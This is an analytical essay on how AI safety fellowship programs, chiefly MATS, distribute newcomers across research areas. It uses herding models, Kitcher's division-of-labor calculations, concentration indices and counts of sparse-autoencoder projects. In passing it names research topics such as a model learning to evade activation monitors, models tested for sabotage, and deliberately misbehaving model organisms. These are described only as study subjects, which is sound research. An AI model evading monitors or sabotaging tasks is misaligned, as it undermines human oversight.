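People might also follow the crowd against their own judgment to protect their reputations. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this in 1990 for managers making investment decisions. In their model, able managers tend to notice the same true facts and therefore agree, while poor managers act on noise. An employer who cannot observe ability directly will therefore treat agreement as a sign of it.

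A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all newcomers are able, and nobody knows which half. The able ones all hold the same opinion about a method, and it is right 80% of the time. The others guess at random. An employer looks at two newcomers and asks how likely it is that one of them is able:

| Her choice | It was the better method | It was the worse method |
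|---|---|---|
| Same as her colleague's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from her colleague's | 53% | 13% |

The employer began by giving the newcomer a 50% chance of being capable. She loses most of her reputation if she is wrong alone, but almost none if her colleague is wrong too. Agreeing with her colleague helps her reputation even when she turns out to be right. So a newcomer who privately thinks the popular method is a little worse may still be wise to choose it.

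The table assumes that the employer takes each choice as the person's own judgment. An employer who knows that newcomers copy will learn less from agreement. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) starts from the idea that science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, which should discourage herding by drawing people out of oversubscribed programs, and then investigates how that incentive can fail. The incentive to be first is probably weak for beginners. Programs and employers judge a first project mainly as evidence of skill, and a competent project in a crowded area shows skill at least as well as one in an empty area, because the assessors know what good work in the crowded area looks like.

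The evidence that reputation drives alignment newcomers is mostly anecdotal. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one researcher said that almost all junior researchers have reason to keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that short grants had kept them doing it. That is pressure to show results, which may or may not lead newcomers to popular methods.

### Telling the explanations apart

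The three explanations imply different responses to the same change in a newcomer's situation.

| Change | If ease drives the crowd | If copying does | If reputation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers cannot see what others chose | Little changes | They spread out | They spread out |
| Nobody will judge them on the project | Little changes | Little changes | They spread out |
| Another method gets better tools | They move to it | They stay until someone they trust moves | They stay until employers approve |
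| A respected team publishes a negative result | Little changes | The crowd breaks up quickly | They leave once employers do |

Interest in sparse autoencoders fell even as their tools improved, which is evidence that ease alone doesn't explain what newcomers choose. The negative results of March 2025 may have ended a cascade, or people may have read those results and sensibly changed their minds, and we can't tell which from the record of posts. Concern for reputation could also explain the drop, since the team that published the results belonged to a large employer in the area.

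A program could test for copying more directly. SPAR, for example, already knows how many people apply to each project, so it could show the running totals to a random half of its applicants and hide them from the rest. Any difference in how the two groups spread their applications across projects would come from seeing the totals.

### Ordinary reasons for interpretability's popularity

Some critics suspect that money influences what newcomers work on. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues that AI companies gain from interpretability because it helps them find inefficiencies in their models, and that commercial incentives channel idealistic people into such work. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated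 grantmakers. Two interpretability researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisors, funders need people to fund and there is free pizza.

Replies to the rocket post offered simpler explanations. One researcher doubted that interpretability had yet made any major difference to what AI systems can do, and so thought companies had gained little from it. This researcher thought people choose it for the quick feedback, which Nanda also values, while most other directions that might help with advanced AI are miserable to work on. The researcher often argues that more people should work on them anyway, and so agrees with Wentworth about the result without suspecting anyone's motives. Another commenter, who had spoken with many newcomers, said that interpretability is easier to understand and seems less strange to academics. The post's author later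 acknowledged that commenters had raised other reasons for interpretability's popularity, including that it trains people for ordinary machine learning jobs.

Intellectual appeal also draws newcomers to interpretability. Ngo compared asking what interpretability is for to asking Galileo to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Charbel-Raphaël, despite his criticism of interpretability, schedules it early in his seminars because even rough introductions to it engage students more than carefully prepared sessions on AI risk.

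These explanations account better for newcomers' choice of research area than for their choice of method. Curiosity about how a network computes, or a wish for skills that employers pay for, would lead a newcomer to interpretability rather than philosophy. But neither is a reason to train a sparse autoencoder instead of fitting probes or tracing a single computation through a small model, since she can satisfy her curiosity and learn much the same engineering with any of them. The tools and the example of other people are more likely causes of the concentration on sparse autoencoders in 2024.

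## The case that programs should manage the mix

Some people argue that programs should deliberately manage the mix of research because they already determine it, whether they mean to or not. Funders limit how many places a program has, the program picks the mentors, and the mentors pick the fellows. On this view, newcomers decide rather little, whereas those who defend clustering and those who call it herding both assume that newcomers decide.

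### How MATS filled its places in winter 2023–24

MATS chooses mentors before it looks at fellows. Explaining this for the winter 2023–24 program, it said it thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. It also said it could not know how many fellows it could afford until it had mentors, because the amount funders gave depended on how much they liked the list of mentors.

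MATS compared prospective mentors by asking how much each one's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether exploring it might open up a new direction for the field. It also considered each mentor's experience, what they would otherwise do with the time, and how supporting them would affect the wider field. It didn't just add up the scores, because a mentor's value depends on who else is chosen, and a fifth mentor on a topic adds less than the first. MATS described its aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some would succeed even if others proved unworkable.

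MATS then didn't have enough money to give mentors all the fellows they wanted, so it gave each place to the mentor with whom one more fellow would add the most, up to a limit the mentor had set. Suppose, with made-up scores, that an experienced mentor's first four fellows are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 points, that the value falls to 3 by the eighth, and that a new mentor's first fellow is worth 6. The experienced mentor gets four places before the new one gets any, but the new one gets a place before the experienced one gets an eighth. One mentor took ten of the 63 fellows that winter, so the choice of a single mentor could settle the research area of about a sixth of the cohort.

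Funders affected both how many fellows started and how many continued. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let MATS take about 18 more fellows on the same budget. At the end of the program, 42 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, to pay for an extension, and it funded 30 of them.

MATS worried that it might unintentionally steer the field if it supported too many mentors with one style of research. It had about 60 fellows, and it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers.

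### What came of two plans

After that winter, MATS concluded that it had too much interpretability, especially mechanistic interpretability. It planned to take fewer mentors in that area and more in evaluations, scalable oversight and control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. It also planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

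The first plan began to take effect in summer 2024, when MATS aimed to cut interpretability's share of fellows from 44% to 35%. When a reader asked whether anything had changed, one mentor counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39, compared with about 8 out of 23 the previous winter. The mentor who had taken ten fellows replied that the number of fellows matters much more than the number of mentors and is harder for outsiders to check.

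The advisory board was in place for the winter 2024–25 program. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and got 12, who came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The 87 prospective mentors together wanted 223 fellows, and MATS planned to take 80. Advisors rated prospective mentors, mostly in their own fields, on a scale of 1 to 10, and the median mentor had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. It picked some of those who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, and for neglected areas it paid special attention to the advisors who specialized in them.

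MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, the lowest rate of any track, compared with 31 of the 62 applicants in its other four tracks. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, so they don't appear to have been protecting their own field. But interpretability mentors received about 2.6 fellows each, and the others about 1.9, so interpretability had 18% of the mentors and 23% of the fellows. A program that manages the mix only by selecting mentors can lose some of the effect when it assigns fellows to them.

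MATS made all these adjustments by research area. None of them limits how many fellows work on the same method, so MATS could plan for less interpretability in summer 2024 and still get several papers on sparse autoencoders. To manage methods, a program would have to ask mentors what their fellows are likely to do and compare the answers before allocating places.

MATS at first kept the advisors' names secret, comparing this to anonymous peer review, and published only how many worked in each field. One reader objected that these totals gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and that anonymous review was a recent invention without a great record. MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Neel Nanda, and said the other two had asked not to appear. The names matter for the mix because several advisors lead research groups that hire from programs like MATS. Advisors had to declare conflicts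 of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

### Who shapes fellows' interests

The main public dispute about this began with a survey that asked fellows which employers they wanted to see at a career fair. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. Akash, who works in AI policy and admitted that this might bias him, suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere, such as at a government AI safety institute or a new organization.

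MATS answered that the fellows worked on topics for which the AI companies had some of the world's leading teams. Akash thought this explanation was partly backwards, because MATS picks the mentors and selects the fellows, so the cohort's interests result from the program's choices. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, another mentorship program, which had decided that two-thirds of its fellows would work on governance or technical governance. He would move MATS close to that split if he could.

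MATS replied that it could not find the mentors. For summer 2023 it had approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested. For the next summer and winter it approached 25 and asked them to spread the word, which brought seven more expressions of interest. Its summer 2024 plans were not limited by funding, and it promised more governance places if good mentors appeared. It also suspected that other fellowships had already taken most of the available people, and that some governance researchers avoided MATS because of its ties to alignment and to the Berkeley community around LessWrong.

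The reply is fairly convincing for the rounds they were arguing about, since a program can't assign fellows to mentors who have turned it down. It had become weaker by winter 2024–25, when 15 governance and strategy researchers applied to be mentors and MATS accepted six, who received eight fellows in total. MATS may have had good reasons to reject the other nine, but by then it was choosing among governance mentors, so the size of that part of the cohort was partly its own decision.

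MATS could also point out that interpretability was the most popular area among the 1,331 people who had applied by spring 2024 and among prospective mentors. That doesn't settle the question either, because people apply to programs that offer what they already want to do, and MATS had been offering a great deal of interpretability. Akash similarly argued that some people want to work at the AI companies because of the research, while others take up the research because they want to work there.

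Mentors' selection criteria also affect which area a newcomer works in. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, mentors in interpretability streams give a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in oversight and control streams care more about software engineering and soft skills. Two equally able people can therefore end up in different areas.

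Some newcomers can choose. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who could apply to 40 mentors for summer 2024, interviewed with 12, received five offers and went elsewhere. But the applicant later learned that this was unusual for the cohort, and MATS had accepted only 15% of its applicants in the previous round, so most people with an offer probably had only one.

### Why a group should split when its members would not

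Even if programs can set the mix of methods, they need a reason to set one that differs from what newcomers would choose. The philosopher Kitcher gives one in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. They all use the method that everyone agrees gives each chemist a better chance, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group did badly because the last few people to join the better method added almost nothing.

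An alignment program faces a version of this problem. Suppose 20 newcomers can work on method A, which has a 60% chance of being sound, or method B, which has a 30% chance. Each person working on a sound method has a 10% chance of finding its key result, and nobody working on an unsound method finds anything.

With n people on A, the chance that at least one of them gets A's key result is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). If all 20 work on A, that is 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.53. If 13 work on A and 7 on B, the chances of getting each method's key result are 0.45 and 0.16, so the expected number of results is about 0.60. Splitting the group helps because each additional person on A adds less than the one before. The twentieth person on A adds only 0.008 to the expected number of results, while the first person on B adds 0.03.

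Kitcher derives the best split for a case of this form. If k measures how quickly extra people help, N is the number of people, and p_A and p_B are the two methods' chances of being sound, the number to put on A is:

n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

Here k is 0.105, because 0.9 is e^−0.105, and the formula gives 13.3. A program should put its first seven newcomers on A and begin staffing B with the eighth.

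Self-interest might do some of this without a planner. In Kitcher's account, a credit-seeking scientist's chance of winning credit is the chance that her method works divided by the number of people using it. In our example, credit seekers would settle at 18 on A and 2 on B, since nobody could then do better by switching. That split gives 0.57 expected results, which captures about half of the possible gain. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that rewarding whoever is first helps spread researchers across programs. That reward probably does little to motivate beginners, though.

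Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that switching methods sets researchers back, so it is easier to plan the division of labor while training and recruiting them than to rearrange it later. If he is right, a program for newcomers is one of the best places to manage the mix, because its fellows lose the least by starting on B.

### When the gain disappears

Suppose nobody can mentor the 7 people on B, and each one's chance of finding the result falls from 10% to 2%. The 13/7 split then gives 0.49, which is worse than putting everyone on A. If an unsupervised newcomer's chance is below about 2.7%, moving even one person to B is a loss. This supports MATS's reply to Akash that diversifying into an area without mentors can be worse than not diversifying. Even a mentor with little time is worth recruiting, because the program still gets about half of the gain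 if B's only mentor can take two people.

B must also have at least about an 8% chance of being sound. Below that, the twentieth person on A is worth more than the first on B.

The calculation also assumes that each person helps independently, but some methods produce little until a critical mass of people has built the tools and data. With two such methods, Kitcher finds that the group should staff both if each reaches its full promise with fewer than half of the available people, but that everyone should work on the better one if it needs them all. Sparse autoencoder projects may have been closer to this second situation before there were trained dictionaries to download than they were in 2025.

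Finally, the right measure depends on whether a second result is worth anything. Kitcher simplifies his algebra by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed. If A and B can both succeed independently, and either result would solve the same problem, the program should care about the chance of getting at least one. The table gives both measures. Its last column shows what happens if the program is wrong about the methods and B is the one with a 0.6 chance.

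| People on A and B | Expected results | Chance of at least one result | Expected results if the chances are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 18 and 2 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 13 and 7 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

When one result is enough, the 13/7 split has almost no advantage, and the best split is 16 and 4, which gives a 0.54 chance of getting one. The case for a wide mix is therefore strongest when methods address different problems, such as finding hidden goals and supervising work that people can't check, and much weaker when they are two ways of doing the same job.

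These numbers depend on the form of the model. Michael Weisberg reports in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of his research project, that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, got qualitatively different behavior, and concluded that the models were not robust. The point about the twentieth person probably still holds, because it requires only diminishing returns, but the figure of 13 is not reliable enough to base a program on.

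### Other ways to set the mix

A quota is the most direct tool, and ERA's two-thirds share for governance works much like one. A quota fixes the planned mix, but if the neglected area has few good mentors, the program must leave places empty or fill them with weaker streams. MATS's targets for summer 2024 were more flexible because it set them partly according to which mentors were available.

Tracks influence the mix by giving people something to apply to. MATS had five in summer 2026 and added two for autumn. Its interpretability, evaluations and control streams all recruit through the Empirical track, so the tracks can help balance technical work against policy, but not popular technical methods against unpopular ones. In winter 2024–25, interpretability and evaluations were separate tracks.

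MATS also runs a pooled stream, with one application for all its mentors. Fellows choose a project after hearing the pitches, so they know more when they decide. But they all choose at the same time after the same pitches, which makes it easy to copy one another unless the mentors limit how many can join each project.

Funders could act before any program does by issuing a request for proposals that names neglected topics and invites researchers to apply for money to work on them. That would help with the shortage that MATS described, because it would give senior people a reason to take up a topic and then supervise others on it. But funders, instead of programs, would then have to judge which topics deserve support.

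Prediction markets could help with that judgment. Traders would bet on whether a project or method will succeed, and the price would estimate its chances. But a program that backed only the option with the higher price would repeat the chemists' mistake. In the example, a perfect market would price A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, and the program would still need to work out that B should get some of the people. Someone would also have to define success in advance. "Accepted at a conference" is easy to settle but would favor popular methods, while "reduced the risk from advanced AI" might never be settled.

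### Whether program staff can judge methods

One objection is that program staff have no special ability to pick methods, and MATS largely accepts this. It describes its process as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. MATS designed this process to work even though its staff are not experts in every branch of the field.

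Programs' record of choosing people gives some reason for modesty about choosing methods. *MATS fellow selection* reports that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them, although this may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had done well on it. In the ninth cohort, MATS moved some of the review from individual streams to a central process. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares the cohorts before and after this change, and the wider analysis it belongs to finds no visible jump in mentors' ratings. Judging a method may be harder than judging a person, since it can take years to learn whether the method works.

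But a program doesn't need to rank methods well to gain from a mix. In the table, a program that splits its newcomers evenly gets 0.59 expected results whichever method is better, about 0.02 less than a program that knows the true chances. A program that puts everyone on its favorite gets 0.53 if it is right and 0.26 if it is wrong. So the less a program trusts its judgment, the more evenly it should spread people over the serious candidates.

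Poor judgment does more damage when a program decides which candidate methods are serious. Suppose a program spreads its 20 newcomers evenly over A and four other methods, each with a 2% chance of being sound. It can expect only 0.23 results, less than half what it would get by following the crowd to A. An area may be neglected because it is hard to enter or because people have looked at it and found nothing, and a program that rewards neglect for its own sake will fund both kinds.

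Advisors can help tell these apart, but they know one another and read much of the same material, so their errors are probably correlated, as newcomers' are. MATS said it took some mentors rated between 5 and 7 partly to counter lingering biases in its sample of advisors. That is a sensible precaution, and it leaves the final choice of exceptions with MATS staff.

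## How research areas have been shared out in program cohorts

MATS decided after winter 2023–24 that it had too much interpretability. Its figures suggest that interpretability's share then fell, from 44% that winter to about 16% in summer 2025, while oversight and control became the largest area. The comparison is rough because the figures count projects in one year, fellows in another and streams in a third.

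The table states what each percentage is a share of. A dash marks a missing figure, and the winter 2025–26 cohort is missing altogether.

| MATS cohort | Share of | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects by 60 fellows | 20% (mechanistic only) | 33% | – | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | Research by 63 fellows | 44% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
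| Summer 2024, plan | Fellows' research | 35% | 17% | 27% | 21% |
| Winter 2024–25, plan | 80 fellows | 23% | – | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 fellows | 16% | 17% | 31% | 36% |
| Summer 2026 | 34 empirical streams | 24% | 32% | 38% | 9% |

### Where the MATS figures come from

The summer 2023 shares in *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* are for final projects. MATS let a project count in more than one category, and some fellows' work did not appear at the closing symposium, so the shares aren't a full breakdown of the cohort.

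*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52% of the cohort's closing presentations featured interpretability, which filled the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. MATS later told a reader that 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability. The 44% figure best shows how the cohort's research was divided, but the 37% figure is comparable with the summer 2023 figure, since both count mechanistic interpretability among final projects. On that measure, mechanistic interpretability's share nearly doubled within about six months.

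The 44% who worked on interpretability are about 28 fellows, including Nanda's ten. Without his stream, about 18 of the other 53 fellows, or 34%, would have worked on it.

The summer 2024 figures are what MATS planned before the program began, given the mentors it had, and the actual cohort may have differed. The plan cut interpretability's share by nine percentage points and raised the share for oversight and control by ten. The share for evaluations fell by one point, although MATS had earlier said it wanted more of them. The winter 2024–25 figure is also a plan, based on the number of places MATS gave to mentors in its interpretability track.

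MATS (2025) lists the posters that its summer 2025 fellows presented, sorted by research track. Counting each presenter once gives 30 fellows in oversight and control, 17 in evaluations, 16 in interpretability, 9 in agency (how AI systems make decisions and deal with one another) and 8 in governance and strategy. The cohort had 98 fellows, and most of the remaining 18 probably worked in the security track.

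MATS assigned the tracks, so some of the fall in interpretability's share could come from labeling. Two of the 11 interpretability posters don't clearly involve a model's internals, such as one that uses language models to find biases in the models that score answers during training. At least four posters in other tracks do, including one on whether a model can learn to evade monitors that read its activations and one that uses probes to find how a model represents itself. Moving all six would give interpretability 13 of the 63 posters outside the security track, or 21% instead of 17%, which is still far below its 52% of presentations in winter 2023–24.

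### The summer 2026 selection data

The newest counts are in MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one of 31 analyses in *MATS fellow selection*, dated May 10, 2026. The analysis is unsigned, but its author had access to MATS's application records. It groups the 34 streams that recruited from the Empirical track by subject. In the table, "ranked" means that at least one stream in the group listed the applicant as someone it would take.

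| Group of streams | Streams | Applicants | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) |

The streams add up to 35 because one of them works on both interpretability and oversight, and the author counted it twice.

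A count of streams doesn't show how many fellows work in each area, because it gives a large stream the same weight as one mentor with one fellow. MATS had about 100 mentors that summer, so some of the 34 streams must have been large. The pooled stream, which MATS calls the megastream, has dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, who work on control, oversight, model internals, security and other subjects.

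The count also leaves out three streams that had dropped out and Nanda's stream, which was excluded because he selects fellows separately. Omitting his stream makes the interpretability count too low. Some other streams could have gone in more than one group. For example, a stream that lists capability evaluations, control and monitoring was put in the evaluations group because evaluations came first. Moving it would lower the evaluations count from 11 to 10 and raise the other group's count from 13 to 14.

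The author's commentary is less reliable than the counts. The author claims that control and oversight streams strongly prefer applicants with weaker mathematics, but the coefficient in the accompanying results is slightly positive (0.15).

MATS lists interpretability, control, evaluations, governance, cybersecurity and agent foundations among the cohort's subjects but doesn't report how many fellows worked on each, so the only breakdown by subject comes from one unsigned analysis. A list of the cohort's posters, like the one from 2025, would show the actual split.

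The summer 2026 split is consistent with the year before. Counting only the three big technical areas, which leaves out governance, theory and security, interpretability's share was 56% in winter 2023–24 and 44% in the summer 2024 plan. It was 25% of fellows in summer 2025 and 25% of streams in summer 2026, or 27% with Nanda's stream included. The decline seems to have ended by 2025.

### How concentrated the cohorts were

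Interpretability could shrink while the cohort as a whole stayed just as concentrated, if fellows all moved to the same new area. The concentration index measures this. With s₁, s₂ and so on as the shares of each area, it is

C = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If everyone works on one area, C is 1. If fellows divide equally among four areas, C is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. In general, 1/C is the number of equal areas that would give the same C, so a cohort with a C of 0.2 is as concentrated as one divided equally among five areas.

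For winter 2023–24, the three reported shares give

0.44² + 0.18² + 0.17² = 0.194 + 0.032 + 0.029 = 0.255

The other 21% of the research adds 0.21², or 0.044, to the index if it was all in one area, and almost nothing if it was scattered over very many small ones. The true index is therefore between 0.25 and 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 to 3.9 equal areas. The same calculation for the summer 2024 plan gives a range of 0.22 to 0.27.

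These ranges overlap from 0.25 to 0.27, so the plan may not have been less concentrated than the cohort before it, but it probably was. The unreported part was 21% both times, and if it was divided the same way, the index falls by 0.03. For the plan to be more concentrated, the winter's 21% would have to cover about four areas and the summer's only one, which is unlikely because MATS was adding governance mentors for the summer. Still, a fall of 0.03 is small for a program that had announced it was shifting its portfolio.

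The change by summer 2025 is clearer. Measured by number of fellows, the five tracks with known numbers contribute 0.166 to the index and the remaining 18 fellows add at most 0.034, so the index is between 0.17 and 0.20, equivalent to five or six equal areas. Even 0.20 is below the lowest possible value for winter 2023–24, however the unreported 21% was divided.

The index depends on how the areas are divided, and evaluations and oversight are hard to separate. Several of the 2025 control posters, for example, are about testing whether models will sabotage a task. Merging the two areas raises the 2025 index to between 0.27 and 0.31 and the winter 2023–24 index to between 0.32 and 0.36, so the 2025 index is still lower, though only just.

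Most of the improvement came from the share of fellows working outside the three big technical areas, which grew from 21% to 36%. Among fellows within those three areas, 48% worked on oversight and control in 2025, not far below the 56% who worked on interpretability in winter 2023–24. Because the most popular area changed, it is harder to credit the change to better balance alone. Some of it may be newcomers and mentors following the field's attention from one subject to the next.

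### What applicants and mentors wanted

In spring 2024, interpretability was popular with both applicants and the 54 prospective mentors for the next two programs, so the planned cut to 35% went against the wishes of both groups. MATS still expected interpretability to remain its largest track.

The following winter, interpretability researchers made up about 28% of mentor applicants but received 23% of the fellows. Interpretability would probably have had a larger share of that cohort without the advisors' ratings. MATS could still be selective in summer 2025, when it accepted about half of its 115 prospective mentors.

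Applicants' preferences are harder to infer from the 2026 counts because people could apply to as many streams as they liked within their tracks. Interpretability streams drew 604 applicants, and control and oversight streams drew 627. But only about 600 people advanced through the Empirical track to the stage where they chose streams, so many of them probably applied to streams in all three big groups. The nearly equal counts therefore don't reveal which area they preferred.

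Interpretability may still have been the most sought-after area. It drew almost as many applicants as control and oversight with five fewer streams, or 76 people per interpretability stream compared with 48 per control stream. Its applicants were also the least likely of the three big groups to be ranked, which could mean that interpretability mentors were pickier. Either way, a newcomer who wanted interpretability in 2026 faced longer odds than one who wanted control.

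Getting into MATS has become harder overall. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026. That is roughly 13 applications per place in 2024 and 18 in 2026. With so many applicants per place, fellows' research areas depend more on which streams exist than on what the average applicant would have picked.

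### Other programs

ERA is concentrated on purpose, with a two-thirds share for governance. If we treat governance as one area, ERA's concentration index is at least (2/3)², or 0.44, which is far higher than MATS's index even in winter 2023–24. This is not necessarily a problem, because two specialized programs can add up to a balanced intake if they specialize in different things.

SPAR's projects appear more varied. SPAR (2026) lists 137 projects for its spring round, most with two or more subject tags. Of the first 53 listed, 19 are tagged as governance or policy, eight as evaluations, eight as control or scalable oversight, and six as mechanistic interpretability. Five are about biosecurity. Some projects fall into more than one of these groups, so I would not turn the tags into an index, and the first 53 may not be typical of the rest.

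The tags are also loose. For example, a project on rounding a model's numbers to make its outputs exactly reproducible is tagged "developmental interpretability". Even so, governance accounts for 36% of this sample and mechanistic interpretability for only 11%. Among MATS fellows in summer 2025, governance accounted for 8%.

SPAR's list counts projects offered, and popular projects may take more mentees or, as in the fall 2025 round, get far more applications.

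### Newcomers and the wider field

Whether 44% was too much depends partly on how common interpretability work was in the wider field. If nearly half of all safety researchers worked on it, the cohort would resemble the field it was joining.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active technical AI safety organizations have 604 full-time equivalent staff. It classes 122 of them (20%) as working at interpretability organizations and 100 (17%) at evaluations organizations. Half of the evaluations staff are at the UK's AI Security Institute. The largest category, with 190 people, mixes several areas, including scalable oversight, robustness and the training programs.

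The author assigned each organization to a single category, which distorts the shares. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, although the company also has a team that works on other alignment problems. Google DeepMind's 30 are all in the mixed category, although they include its interpretability team. If none of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability, that field's share would fall to 14%. The author calls the headcounts intuitive guesses, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and one reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

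These errors are too small to explain the difference from winter 2023–24, even allowing for the year or more between the two counts. That winter, the share of MATS fellows working on interpretability was about twice the share of the field's staff doing so. By summer 2025, it was slightly below the field's share.

Interpretability has a higher share among published papers. Researchers recently used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019, and it classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 of these papers (28%), followed by methods for training models to behave well (457) and defending models against adversarial inputs (298). About three-quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, so the totals mostly reflect recent work. Compared with these papers too,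 the winter 2023–24 cohort was unusually heavy on interpretability and the summer 2025 cohort was light.

| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows, summer 2025 | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| SPAR, first 53 projects, spring 2026 | 11% (mechanistic) | 15% | 15% |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 20% | 17% | 2% (control only) |
| Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | 28% | 2% (dangerous capabilities) | 10% |

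The figure for conference papers on oversight and control combines scalable oversight, monitoring and control. Control by itself accounts for nine of the 2,328 papers. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, account for five. At MATS, four posters in summer 2025 alone had "model organism" in their titles.

Some of this gap comes from how papers and staff were counted. The language model gave each paper a single subject, so a paper that builds a model organism to study deception may be among the 34 on scheming and deception. Conference counts also miss the large amount of safety research that appears only in workshops, preprints and blog posts. The staff figure for control is too low as well, because it covers only 11 people at two organizations, Redwood Research and Luthien. Control researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI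 Security Institute are counted in other categories.

Even after generous corrections, oversight and control accounted for a much larger share of newcomers at MATS in 2025 than of papers at the conferences. The program may have been placing people in areas with few researchers, or these areas may have been starting to get crowded before the papers came out. In 2023, it would have been similarly hard to tell which explanation fit interpretability.

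## How many first projects used sparse autoencoders, and what followed them

No program appears to have published the share of its 2024 projects that used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but MATS has public project lists for several cohorts. Counts from these lists suggest that between 18% and 25% of its summer 2024 fellows worked on SAEs, and about 2% did a year later. Most of the 2024 SAE fellows had the same few mentors, who have since moved on to other topics.

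### Counting SAE projects at MATS

The simplest rule is to count a paper if the authors mention in the title or abstract that they trained, tested, used or analyzed SAEs. MATS lists 35 papers for summer 2024, and 11 of them (31%) qualify. Seven are about the method: three new designs, two ways to measure quality, a theory of what SAEs should optimize and a critique of the idea that the items in an SAE's dictionary are a model's basic units. The other four use SAEs for another purpose, such as removing hazardous biology knowledge from a model or explaining why a model invents facts about unfamiliar people. The rule leaves out a review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which covers far more than SAEs.

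The 11 papers have 16 different fellows among their authors, or 18% of a cohort of about 90. Several fellows wrote more than one paper, so the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of fellows involved.

That is a minimum, since only 50 fellows appear on the list. The other 40 or so may have worked on something that never became a paper, or on a paper that MATS left out. If they worked on SAEs as often as the 50 did, the share would be 32%, but this is probably too high because fellows outside interpretability seem to be missing more often. Half of the 50 wrote interpretability papers, although MATS had planned for interpretability to make up 35% of the cohort's research. If the plan held, about 32 fellows worked on interpretability and only about seven of them are missing. Even if all seven worked on SAEs, the total would be 23 fellows, or about a quarter of the cohort. That estimate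 would be too low if mentors took more interpretability fellows than planned.

Some of these were not first projects either. *Can Rager*, MATS's profile of one of the 16, describes a physics graduate who had gone through ARENA and AI Safety Camp and already worked on finding circuits in language models.

The same rule gives lower numbers for the previous cohort. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 19 papers from the winter 2023–24 program, two of them about SAEs. A third is about transcoders, a similar method that approximates one of a model's layers instead of reconstructing its activations.

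| MATS cohort | Projects listed | On SAEs | Fellows on SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 19 papers | 3 (16%), with transcoders | 6 of 63 (10%) |
| Summer 2024 | 35 papers | 11 (31%) | 16 of about 90 (18%) |
| Summer 2025 | 63 posters | 1 (2%) | 2 of 98 (2%) |

The rise between the first two cohorts is likely but not certain. Nanda had ten fellows in winter 2023–24, and only five of them appear on the list. If the other five also worked on SAEs, the winter share would be 17%, about the same as the summer minimum. Within interpretability the change looks larger, from 3 of 9 papers to 11 of 17. MATS was planning to cut interpretability's share of fellows at the time, so SAEs probably became more common within a shrinking area.

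The summer 2025 figures are based on better evidence, because every fellow presented a poster. They exclude the security track, where SAEs are unlikely to appear. But the abstracts are only a few sentences long, so fellows may have used SAEs without mentioning them. Three more posters may involve SAEs. One compares "white-box" techniques for uncovering a model's secrets, one describes interpretable concepts in a model's reasoning, and one is about how training reuses a model's existing features. Counting all three would bring the total to five fellows, or 5%.

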